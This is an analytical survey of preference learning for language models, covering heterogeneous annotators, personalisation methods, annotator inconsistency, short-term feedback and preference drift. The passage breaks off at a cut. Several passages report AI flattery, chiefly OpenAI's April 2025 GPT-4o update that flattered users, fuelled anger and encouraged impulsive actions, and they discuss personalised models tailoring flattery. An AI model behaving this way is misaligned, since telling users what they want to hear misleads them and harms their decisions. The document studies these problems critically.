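A developer may want to know how people differ even when training a single policy for everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) studies how much information the developer needs to maximise average utility. Anonymous comparisons don't provide enough, however many there are.

They found that linking just two choices by the same person already helps. Suppose half of users value response y₂ at 4 units more than y₁, and the rest are indifferent, so the average difference is 2. The first half choose y₂ 98% of the time and the others 50%, which makes 74% overall. DPO assumes that everyone is alike, so it reads 74% as a difference of about 1. The corrected version predicts the win rate as

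σ(h) + ½ · σ″(h) · V

where h is the difference in the policy's implicit scores, σ″ is the curvature of the logistic function, and V is the variance of the utility difference between people. Here V is 4. At the correct difference, h = 2, the formula predicts 72%, close to the true 74%, whereas σ(2) alone predicts 88%. Training with the correction would therefore end up near the right answer.

The developer estimates V from the linked choices by training a second model to predict how often the same person would choose y₂ on two separate occasions. If everyone had the same preferences, this would be the win rate squared, or 55%. In the example it is 61%, and the excess shows how much people differ. Nobody has to judge the same pair twice, because the second model generalises from linked choices about different pairs. In a small artificial test, the correction moved DPO away from a compromise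 and towards the responses with the highest average utility, though it worked better when made stronger than is theoretically correct.

With much more information, the developer can calculate the average utility difference exactly instead of approximating it. Suppose one person of each user type judges every pair, and the types are equally common. For a single type, the odds of choosing y₂ over y₁ are e raised to the utility difference. Because the types choose independently, the odds that they all choose y₂ rather than all choose y₁ are e raised to the sum of their utility differences. Training only on the unanimous pairs therefore recovers that sum, and dividing it by the number of types gives the average.

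Keeping only the pairs on which all user types agree can waste most of the data. If ten types were close to indifferent about a pair, they would all agree about once in 512 times, and the developer would discard the other votes. Shirali and colleagues proved that methods like DPO, which train the policy directly on the choices, cannot avoid this waste if they are to be consistent, meaning that they reach the best policy given unlimited data. With more than three user types, any consistent loss for such a method must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

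1. Each pattern of votes makes the loss push the policy's score difference up or down. At the correct difference the pushes have to cancel on average, whatever the types' utilities are.
2. Suppose some types almost always choose y₂ and others almost always choose y₁, just as strongly, so that they offset each other. One remaining type is unsure, with odds a of choosing y₁. Only two patterns of votes then occur. Their pushes must cancel, which fixes the ratio between them.
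3. Now let two types be unsure, with odds a and b. Four patterns occur. With the ratios from step 2, the total push is proportional to g · (1 − a) · (1 − b), where g is the push from one of the four patterns.
4. The total has to be zero for all values of a and b, so g must be zero. Split votes can't influence the policy at all.

A developer can avoid this problem by giving up direct training. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores, relabelling the pairs with the average, and then running DPO as usual. This uses all the votes, but the developer has to train and store a reward model for every type.

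In their largest test, the researchers relabelled HH-RLHF using three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. Training on unanimous pairs raised DPO's agreement with the true average utility from 67.4% to 71.7%, and a reward model's from 89.6% to 93.9%. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the researchers redrew the simulated votes on each pair until all three types agreed. This avoided the loss of data that a real project would face.

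### A policy for each type of user

Averaging users' utilities still produces one response for everyone. A developer can personalise responses by training several policies and matching users to them. Chidambaram and colleagues do this without knowing the user types in advance, using expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for sorting data into hidden groups.

1. The developer picks a number of types, makes that many copies of the reference model, and assumes at first that the types are equally common.
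2. For each annotator, the program calculates how well each policy predicts all of that annotator's choices, and turns the results into probabilities of belonging to each type.
3. It trains every policy on everybody's choices with DPO, giving each annotator's choices a weight equal to their probability of belonging to that type. It also updates the estimate of how common each type is.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3.

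The calculation in step 2 identifies an annotator's type much more reliably when the data include several of their choices. Suppose there are two equally common types, and each of an annotator's choices has a probability of 0.7 under the first type's policy and 0.4 under the second's. The probability that the annotator belongs to the first type is 64% after one choice, 94% after five, and over 99% after ten.

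*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proved that a similar approach can recover nearly everyone's preferences. The method counts each item's net wins for each user, groups users with similar counts, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to each group. But it works for a fixed list of items, such as films, that many users compare. Two annotators in a language dataset seldom see the same responses, so a policy or reward model has to generalize from one text to another.

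Chidambaram and colleagues tested their method on simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 questions according to their country's opinion polls. Accuracy averaged 73.5% across the countries when each was given the policy that suited it best, compared with 73.0% for ordinary DPO. Even when each person's country was known during training, accuracy reached only 74.0%, so personalisation could not have helped much on this task. The method did better on another measure, the margin by which a policy favours the chosen answer.

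The developer also has to choose a policy for each new user. When a user's type is unknown, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies into one that limits the loss of the worst-served type. On the opinion data, this reduced the largest loss to 1.73, from 3.18 under ordinary DPO.

### A position for each user

People don't fit neatly into a few types; someone may want mostly sympathy with a little advice, for example. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) represent each user as a blend of a few prototypes and train a reward model that scores responses differently for different users.

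1. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a small network places the response in a shared space.
2. The same space contains K prototypes, each standing for one kind of taste. A user's position is a weighted average of the prototypes, with weights that add up to 1.
3. In one version of the method, a response scores higher the closer it lies to the user's position. The chance that the user chooses y₁ over y₂ is σ(d₂² − d₁²), where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the user to each response.
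4. Training adjusts the network, the prototypes and everyone's weights together, using the choices of all annotators.
5. For a new user, the developer freezes the network and prototypes and fits only the K weights.

In a one-dimensional example, response A and the advice prototype are at 0, and response B and the sympathy prototype are at 2. A user who is 70% sympathy and 30% advice is at 1.4. Her squared distances are 1.96 to A and 0.36 to B, so she chooses B with probability σ(1.96 − 0.36) = σ(1.6), or 83%. A user with the reverse mixture would choose B 17% of the time.

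Pooling everything except the weights across users reduces the data needed from each one. In the mathematical analysis, the number of choices needed from each user grows with K, the number of prototypes, not with the much larger number of features in a response. However, the model can only represent users whose preferences are a blend of the prototypes. If both prototypes favor a serious reply about the lost job, the model cannot represent a person who wants a joke.

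Chen and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's summarisation data with artificial preferences, in which a majority of users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter. The model predicted 92.8% of the choices of users it had trained on, and 91.6% of new users' choices when given ten choices from each. A single DPO model predicted 59% and 55% respectively. An earlier personalised version of DPO predicted 91% for users it had trained on, but did no better than the single DPO model on new users.

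Length is about the easiest taste to detect, and the results on real people's choices were less clear. On a public collection of choices between generated images, the new model predicted 70.0% correctly, compared with 68.0% for the previous best model trained on the same data. But a version with one prototype shared by everybody also beat the older model, so the improvement doesn't show that personalising helped. When Chen and colleagues added a simulated taste for red or blue tints to the same images, their model predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for an unpersonalised one. The method can evidently find differences when the data contain them. Chen and colleagues suspect that the original collection contained few, because strict instructions and checks had made the annotators judge alike and a small number of people had supplied most of the choices.

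Data with enough choices from each person are scarce. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a search for real users whose choices could test personalised reward models. One release of Chatbot Arena data has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 people, or about two and a half each. The researchers kept only people with at least five preference pairs, and only questions where personal taste could matter and pairs on which AI judges disagreed. These filters left 131 people from Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that public websites can collect huge numbers of choices without getting many from any one person. When tastes differ, one person's choices may be no guide to another's.

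Reward models that have not been trained for individual users do poorly at judging which response suits a particular user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests this with pairs of responses that are equal in general quality and differ only in how well they suit the user. The best current reward models, which had learned from their training data to recognise general quality, struggled to pick the right response.

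### Memories in the prompt

The third method needs no preference pairs and no training. The developer stores facts about the user and adds the relevant ones to the frozen model's prompt. For the woman whose sister lost her job, a stored note that the family is religious might be enough to produce a message that mentions prayer.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), by researchers at Cambridge, Stanford, the Technical University of Munich and Harvard, tested whether people like the results. Participants judged responses to their own questions, written with and without their own memories.

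1. Participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts that produced a personal profile, their preferences on ten subjects and 100 recent queries. They could edit the profile, and they added events from the past month.
2. For each query, a search program picked out nine relevant memories.
3. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one response with those memories in its prompt and another without them.
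4. An AI evaluator selected the 15 queries per person for which the memories had changed the response most.
5. The participant read both responses and chose one, or called them about the same.

After quality checks, 821 judgements from 87 people remained. The researchers also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged the model to use the memories.

| Instruction or model | Preferred with memories | Preferred without | About the same |
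|---|---|---|---|
| Use only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Use where relevant: GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Use where relevant: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Use where relevant: Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

Under the ordinary instruction, people preferred the response with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. This difference is too small to show that memories did harm, since chance could easily have produced it even if all 821 judgements had come from this one condition. The evidence against heavy use of memories is stronger, with a gap of nearly 15 points. The differences between models are larger still, which suggests that much depends on how tactfully a model uses memories.

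These figures don't describe everyday use, because the selection in step 4 left out queries for which the memories made little difference, and those may be most queries. Participants also judged single responses, so the study could not measure benefits that build up across conversations, such as not having to explain one's job each time.

The researchers then tried to predict people's choices on the 291 pairs where someone had called one response much better. They had a language model read some of the choices and propose criteria that might explain them. A typical run produced 12 criteria, three of them about memory. A logistic regression learned how much weight to give each one, and it predicted 72.8% of choices correctly for participants it had not trained on. GPT-5.2 was right 59.6% of the time when judging with the same criteria, and 58.1% without them. Always picking the response without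 memories would have scored 55.0%.

The AI judges chose the response with memories more often than people did. People chose it in 45% of these pairs, GPT-5.2 in 67%, and an established reward model in 81%. Using such judges to train or test an assistant would push it towards more personal detail than its users want.

The fitted predictor has one set of weights for all participants, so it captures what people in general want from an assistant that knows them. The number of headings and the length of the response had the most weight, followed by whether the memories were relevant and whether the evidence justified the response's assumptions about the person. Without the memory features, the predictor was still 67.0% accurate.

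Ten participants repeated 75 of their judgements three days later and favoured the same response 68% of the time, or 74% when they had first called it much better. The researchers describe their predictor as approaching 74%, but a perfect predictor could do better than that. If people's lapses are independent, someone who agrees with herself 74% of the time picks her usual favourite about 85% of the time, so a predictor that always chose that favourite would be right about 85% of the time. Some of the gap between the researchers' predictor and 85% may come from individual differences that a shared set of weights can't express, though ten people are too few to tell.

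### Should models adapt to each person?

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on pooled choices serves an average user who doesn't exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct. The mismatch grows with the number of preferences. If 60% of people are in the majority on each of three unrelated matters, such as directness, formality and detail, only 22% are in the majority on all three. Gârbacea adds that people outside the majority are often those the annotators already represented badly, and that personalising could help them without making anyone else worse off.

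That last claim is too strong in light of the memory study, where personalised responses were often worse for the people they were meant to suit. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15 to 30% from personalisation on LaMP, a set of tests that compare a model's output with things the user has written or labelled, but imitating someone's headlines is a different skill from giving them an answer they prefer. The argument that pooled training fails minorities is well supported, but there is little evidence that current personalisation methods serve them better.

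One objection is that a model which learns what a person likes will learn to flatter. Suppose someone asks about her business plans and always picks the response that praises them. A personalised reward model would place her near a prototype that favours praise, and she would then be told that every plan is promising. The memory study cites two 2026 benchmarks that test for flattery in assistants with memory. Gârbacea accepts that a detailed profile could make a model dangerously persuasive, but replies that a model built for the majority also influences people, by making them more alike. The reply is fair but incomplete, because a personalised model can tailor its flattery to each user, while a shared model flatters everyone in the same way.

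Filter bubbles raise a similar worry. A model that knows someone's politics may give them only arguments they agree with, when it summarises the news or explains a law as well as when it recommends articles. Gârbacea responds that shared models have the opposite fault, citing work in which heavy use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a disputed question by nearly 70%. This suggests that uniformity is harmful too, but it doesn't show that personalised models would encourage independent thought. Gârbacea proposes taking into account that many people don't want to live in a bubble, and satisfying people's preferences subject to a requirement for diverse viewpoints, though nobody has yet shown how to set that requirement.

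Every method here reduces users' privacy, because each needs a record of who chose or said what. Even harmless-looking preferences can reveal a person's politics, health or finances. The methods differ in what a user can do about this. She can read and delete a stored note about her divorce, but she can't interpret a weight of 0.7 on the second prototype, even if it encodes something she would rather keep private. The memory study adds that predicting someone's preference for a personal response is not the same as having their consent to keep the information.

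Personalization also means losing shared standards. Regulators can test one model, but they can't test a different one for every user. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", which lets some behaviour vary and keeps the rest the same for everyone.

| What the model does | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adapts freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Adapts with safeguards | Questions of value, sensitive or emotional subjects, vulnerable users |
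| Stays the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

The table sensibly allows behaviour to vary if it mainly affects the user, but not if it affects other people. This would rule out the herbal tea for diabetics whatever the user wanted to hear. But the boundary is harder to draw than the table suggests. Gârbacea's own example treats caveats as a matter of taste, yet leaving them out of an answer about chest pain changes what the answer claims. The same preference can therefore be about tone in one conversation and accuracy in another.

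Some of these difficulties are easier to handle if users state their preferences themselves. Gârbacea wants people to be able to see, correct and reset what a system has inferred about them, and to give instructions that override it. A user can write "keep it short", which a reward model would need several comparisons to infer, and can withdraw the instruction later. Developers began collecting comparisons because people can't always say in advance what they want, but most people can say what length, tone and format they prefer.

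## Does a recorded choice show a settled preference?

Methods that pool people's choices and methods that personalise responses both assume that an annotator who picked a response preferred it. Suppose four annotators compare the texts for the woman whose sister lost her job, and all four pick the sympathetic one.

- Ana has long believed that people in trouble want comfort before advice, and she would choose the same text next month. She has a settled preference.
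- Ben had never thought about it. The word "horrible" caught his eye and made sympathy seem important, but on another day he might have noticed "severance" instead. He formed his preference on the spot.
- Carla wanted the practical text but mixed up the buttons. Her label is a slip of the instrument, which includes the form, the instructions and the scale as well as the buttons.
- Dev didn't care which text the woman sent, but the form required an answer. His choice has no preference behind it.

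Training treats the four labels identically. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues sort annotators' answers into these four kinds in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), and argue that developers should identify each answer's kind before deciding how to combine them.

### Evidence from surveys and psychology

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave at another time. Many seemed to have no stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite later work suggesting that such people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option dramatically changes the pattern of answers.

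Some people have relevant views but no ready-made answer. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in a 1995 article that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. For example, they respond differently to a treatment when its 90% survival rate is described as a 10% death rate. They may also choose option A over option B but give B the higher score when they rate the two separately. A developer who converts ratings into preference pairs therefore can't assume that the same annotators would have made those choices directly.

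Lambert connects this research to the theory behind reward models. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, a single utility function can represent them. The conditions include being able to compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good, and never preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, and that unstable preferences are a particular problem when developers collect a label once and train on it repeatedly.

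Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two actual responses can be easier than answering an abstract political question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are more worried about judgements of harm, political neutrality and emotional support, where annotators may never have considered the question.

### Do annotators agree with themselves?

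A person's settled preference should stay the same when someone asks again later, words the question differently or swaps the order of the responses. It should also be consistent with the person's other choices. Few preference datasets contain the repeated questions needed to check this, but some of PRISM's participants scored very similar exchanges more than once.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of similar exchanges, each pair scored by the same participant. In 136 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on PRISM's scale of 1 to 100. One participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same response to "Hello": "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

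Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the participant may have noticed a real difference, even if small. The researchers report that the median participant was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, and they describe inconsistency as routine. The 56% figure is hard to reconcile with the overall inconsistency rate of 20%, unless a few consistent participants supplied most of the pairs or the median leaves out people who never contradicted themselves.

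For a closer look, the researchers kept the 44 inconsistent pairs with the same prompt, response and model, and classified them by hand.

| Kind of answer | Example of a response | Scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference behind it | An accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure hunt | 89 and 15 | 25 |
| Formed on the spot | A refusal to take sides on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
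| Slip of the instrument | A word-for-word repetition of the user's question | 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Real preference, not yet settled | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person | 63 and 85 | 1 |

These counts can't show how common each kind is in a whole dataset, because the researchers selected cases for their inconsistency, so settled preferences had almost no chance of appearing. The classification also relies on judgement. The researchers reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, which would explain why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges are in the "no preference" group.

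Some of these cases may come from a single turn, because PRISM's later turns paired two responses from one model, which can write the same response twice. One case involves a request for "a small story about chicken and dumplings and homemade biscuits", which few people would type twice in exactly the same words. If the identical responses appeared side by side, the different scores don't show that the participant's opinion changed over time. Several published examples also include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, perhaps because the participant never moved the slider. Measurement error may therefore explain more of the 44 cases than the table suggests.

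Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of prompts that they judged to be the same request in different words.

| Subject of the prompts | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
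| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, many individual ratings changed a great deal, but in both directions, and the averages stayed almost the same. Pooling the ratings would remove most of that inconsistency. For the reactor, the average itself moved by 15 points, so more annotators would not have helped. One annotator rated the first wording 100 and the second 0. The two reactor prompts may not be equivalent, though. The first asks how to increase reactivity while "ignoring alarms", whereas the second asks for a plan to "maximize reactor power output", which an annotator could mistake for an engineering question.

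All of this evidence comes from ratings, and a person's ratings can change while their choice stays the same. If someone scores two responses 80 and 60 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Friday, the preference pair is identical. There is less evidence about repeated choices, though in the memory study ten people agreed with their own earlier choices 68% of the time.

PRISM also contains signs of more lasting tastes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what 1,396 participants said mattered to them with their scores for 29,347 responses. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their scores, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Purely random scores would not show that pattern. But participants' survey rankings of seven general qualities did not predict the weight they gave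 to length. Length, formatting and refusals, which were not in the survey, were at least as closely related to the scores as those seven qualities.

Annotators can be perfectly consistent and still not be answering the intended question. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. If both repeat every choice a month later, a developer might conclude that their values differ when they only read the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the task, or testing statistically whether groups interpret the same question differently.

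### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

In PluriHarms, inconsistency mattered more because it didn't cancel out across annotators. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the average ratings rose and the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

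They interpret this as the unstable ratings being biased towards leniency. But part of the relationship may be arithmetic. An annotator who rates every dangerous prompt between 90 and 100 can't contradict herself by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Removing inconsistent annotators could therefore remove people with moderate views along with people who have no views. Some verdicts would also flip if a developer removed the same number of annotators at random, because many majorities are narrow.

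A developer who filters the data this way might end up with a stricter model without having decided that strictness was right. Screening annotators in advance wouldn't work well either, since their demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation in consistency. Nobody has yet shown that filtering produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave that question open.

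### Would a better noise model be enough?

Defenders of current methods can reply that statisticians already know how to handle unreliable answers. A reward model could estimate how reliable each annotator is and how difficult each comparison is, and give less weight to noisier choices. Someone who picks response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training can reasonably treat it that way.

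Ghafouri and colleagues agree that these tools can help with preferences that people form on the spot, but they argue that the four kinds of label need different treatment, not just different weights. They say developers should first exclude or downweight answers with no preference behind them, find better ways of asking when preferences depend on the moment, and fix the form when it causes mistakes. Only then should developers model the remaining disagreement as a difference in values. They add that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean in one direction, as the lenient harm ratings appeared to do.

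The Bradley-Terry model shows why the direction matters. Suppose 90% of annotators with a settled preference choose response A over response B. If every annotator has a settled preference, A's score is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 higher than B's. Now suppose some of them are replaced by annotators with no settled preference.

| Annotators without a settled preference | How they choose | A wins | A's score minus B's |
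|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% | 2.2 |
| 30% | At random | 78% | 1.3 |
| 50% | At random | 70% | 0.8 |
| 30% | All pick B because it has headings | 63% | 0.5 |
| 50% | All pick B because it has headings | 45% | −0.2 |

Suppose annotators have a settled preference for response A over response B. Random answers weaken the signal but leave A ahead. If many annotators react to the same superficial feature, however, B can come out ahead, and collecting more choices won't correct the error.

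A richer model could correct for the headings, but only with data that separate a passing reaction from a lasting taste for well-organised text. Both sides of the argument therefore need some questions to be repeated with the wording, layout or order changed, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest including a small subset of these. They also propose multiplying each annotator's contribution to the training loss by a measure of that person's consistency. But if the ceiling effect is real, this would also give extra weight to people with extreme views.

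### Choosing before the results are in

Even a settled preference can be a poor guide to what will help. Ana chose the sympathetic text before anyone had sent it, so she could not know whether it would comfort the sister or make her feel that nobody took the lost income seriously.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that training on immediate feedback has a general weakness. A response that saves effort or soothes someone earns approval at once, while any loss of skill or growing dependence shows up much later and may never be measured. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which expertise gradually eroded alongside early productivity gains from AI. They also cite evidence of lasting benefits, such as greater confidence after practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot.

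Much of this evidence concerns the effects of using AI of any kind. A model trained without any human preferences could also do a specialist's thinking for them. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that training on preferences isn't the only cause, and their review doesn't measure how much it contributes.

An experiment at Microsoft Research shows more directly how a quick rating can miss a benefit. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 American workers to write two business briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half used a version that made them specify their message, reader and goal, then plan the structure, before it wrote a draft. The others used an ordinary chat window, as everyone did for the second brief.

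| Measure | With planning steps | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the first brief | 28 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Mental workload during the first brief, from 1 to 10 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Recalled the first topic three days later | 65% | 46% |
| Recalled the second topic three days later | 54% | 38% |

Participants who used the planning steps rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, even though an AI judge scored their briefs 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale. In the second task, which didn't include the steps, they kept most of that advantage and wrote clearer prompts. Human raters who read 107 of the briefs found larger differences of about 0.4 points in both tasks, but they saw the original formatting, which may have influenced them.

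They gave that rating right after the first brief, before they could discover any benefit to the second one or to their memory. But the rating wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a busy worker could sensibly decide that a modest improvement wasn't worth an extra 12 minutes of planning. The recall results are also uncertain, because only 159 people completed the follow-up.

The participants rated a whole interface rather than comparing two responses to the same prompt, and nobody trained a model on their ratings. The experiment shows that what people approve of immediately can differ from what benefits them later, but not how far preference training would push a model towards the easier option. Kewenig and colleagues note a similar pattern in teaching, where students in more demanding classes learn more but feel they have learned less.

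For *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers collected 18,891 choices between explanations meant to help people judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. They then used RLHF to train a language model on these choices. In a new test, people preferred the trained model's explanations to those of an untrained one 62% of the time. But the trained model often pointed to signs of human authorship in texts that an AI had written, so its explanations were not a reliable guide to the right answer.

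### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into the same problem in a widely used product. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model excessively agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company wrote that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

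The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Results on the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

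The trial could not reveal the problem because it relied on the same kind of immediate approval as the new reward. The episode is weaker evidence about preference pairs, since a thumbs-up rates only one response and OpenAI had changed several things at once. But annotators who compare two responses can also favour the one that agrees with them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) cites evidence that both people and reward models rate responses higher when they affirm the user's view.

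The same paper suggests that approval only partly explains sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In its experiments, models deferred to claims from every type of source, and deferred more when the source seemed trustworthy. Agreeing with a mistaken user may partly be an exaggerated form of a useful behavior, taking account of new information in the prompt. Better preference data might therefore reduce sycophancy without eliminating it.

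The harm from a single flattering conversation can be hard to detect. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their writing after getting feedback from assistants that ranged from objective to strongly flattering. Their drafts improved by 0.34 points on a five-point scale with the objective assistant and 0.24 with the most flattering one. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the researchers found no significant difference in the final versions. Participants exchanged about three messages with the assistant per task, so the study could not show what months of praise would do to someone's writing.

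A developer could ask users a few days later whether a response had helped, and train on those answers as well. Many people wouldn't reply, and those who did might credit the response with an outcome that had other causes. Later answers would at least reflect some experience of the consequences. They could also reflect people's preferences about their own preferences, which the economist Albert Hirschman described in work that Lambert cites. Someone may enjoy flattery and still wish for an assistant that didn't offer it. A user who rejects a response she chose a week ago may have learned how the advice turned out, or may now want something different.

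## What happens when users' preferences change?

Preference drift occurs when the responses people prefer change over time. Unlike the inconsistency of an annotator who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100, the change lasts for at least a while. For example, a woman whose sister lost her job might want sympathy from an assistant this year and practical advice next year. Her preference could change for several unrelated reasons, and a fixed dataset misses each of them in a different way.

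### Four kinds of change

The norms of a whole population can change. During a recession, for instance, people might come to see a message without practical help as thoughtless. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes slow drift, such as the effect of an ageing population, from sudden shocks, such as a technological breakthrough. If a developer collects comparisons for two years without dating them, a change in norms can look like disagreement. When 80% of annotators prefer one response in the first year and 80% prefer the other in the second, the combined data look like an even split of opinion. After release, a model whose weights don't change continues to reflect the norms of the period when the data were collected.

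A person's preferences can also change when she learns how a response worked out. She might send her sister the sympathetic text, hear that her sister is sick of sympathy, and pick the practical one next time. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a method for asking people about a model's responses again later, and some participants revised their judgements. A preference pair records only the first judgement. Even a dated dataset would need annotator identifiers to distinguish one person changing her mind from two people disagreeing. If the woman tells a released model about her sister's reply, it can take that into account, but its weights don't change, so it may give the next user the same text.

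Sometimes a person's preferences change only because their situation does. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who is normally cautious but embraces risk after certain events. Recording the date of a comparison helps little here, because the preference may switch back the next day. The dataset is missing a record of the situation. Fixed model weights are less of an obstacle, since a model can respond to a situation that the user describes.

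The researchers trained models to follow a stated preference, using scenarios that each appear twice, with choices that suit opposite preferences. On multiple-choice questions, a small model trained this way picked an option matching the stated preference 85% of the time. Fine-tuning on only one side of each conflict gave about 60%, and ordinary fine-tuning on both sides gave 80%, so most of the gain came from including both sides. The results show that one set of weights can serve the same person in two moods, but the test told the model which preference applied, so it didn't measure whether the model could infer her mood.

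Using a model can change what people want. After months of its patient, attentive replies, a friend's short text might seem cold. Comparisons collected before people had used such a model cannot capture this effect, and later comparisons without dates cannot separate it from other changes. A model with fixed weights doesn't adjust to the change either, even though it helped to cause it. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that models can have lasting effects on people's views. In one experiment, which concerned beliefs rather than preferences between responses, brief conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

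### How much do choices change in two weeks?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave people the same choices on different days. Each choice was about which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, not which of two model responses was better. The researchers described the patients using eight features, such as the years of life a transplant would add and the number of dependent children.

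Participants could attend up to five sessions over two weeks, each with 60 comparisons. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. People changed their answers most often when each patient had several points in their favour.

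Those figures include careless slips. To look for more lasting changes, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often a person's models predicted the same choice. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. Slips alone would not cause this, because they are equally likely however far apart the sessions are. Some people's way of deciding therefore probably changed within two weeks.

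The drift was not necessarily an improvement. Some participants took fewer features into account over time, which could mean they had worked out what mattered or were bored. Others changed without any clear direction. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should adapt when people have reconsidered but not when they are tired, and that people's choices alone don't reveal the difference. The models they trained made 5 to 16% more errors for the people whose preferences were least stable, and those errors increased with time.

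### Giving recent choices more weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a repair for preferences that drift while a dataset is being collected. They start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which scores depend on time:

P(y₁ over y₂ at time t) = σ(r(x, y₁, t) − r(x, y₂, t))

The developer wants the scores at the present time, T, but almost all the choices are older. The method doesn't try to model how the scores moved. It fits one set of present scores to all the choices and gives older choices less influence. Applied to DPO, this gives the loss

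L(π) = −sum of γ^(T−t−1) · log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

The part after the logarithm is the same as in ordinary DPO. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and t is the time step when the annotator made the choice. The newest comparisons have an exponent of 0, so they count in full. With γ = 0.95, a comparison whose exponent is 20 counts 36% as much as the newest, and one whose exponent is 50 counts 8%. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches that of ordinary DPO.

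Take 100 weeks of comparisons between the practical text and the sympathetic one, with the same number each week. For 80 weeks, 20% of annotators choose the practical text. Then a recession begins, and for the last 20 weeks 80% choose it. If the model could fit this pair exactly, it would learn the following:

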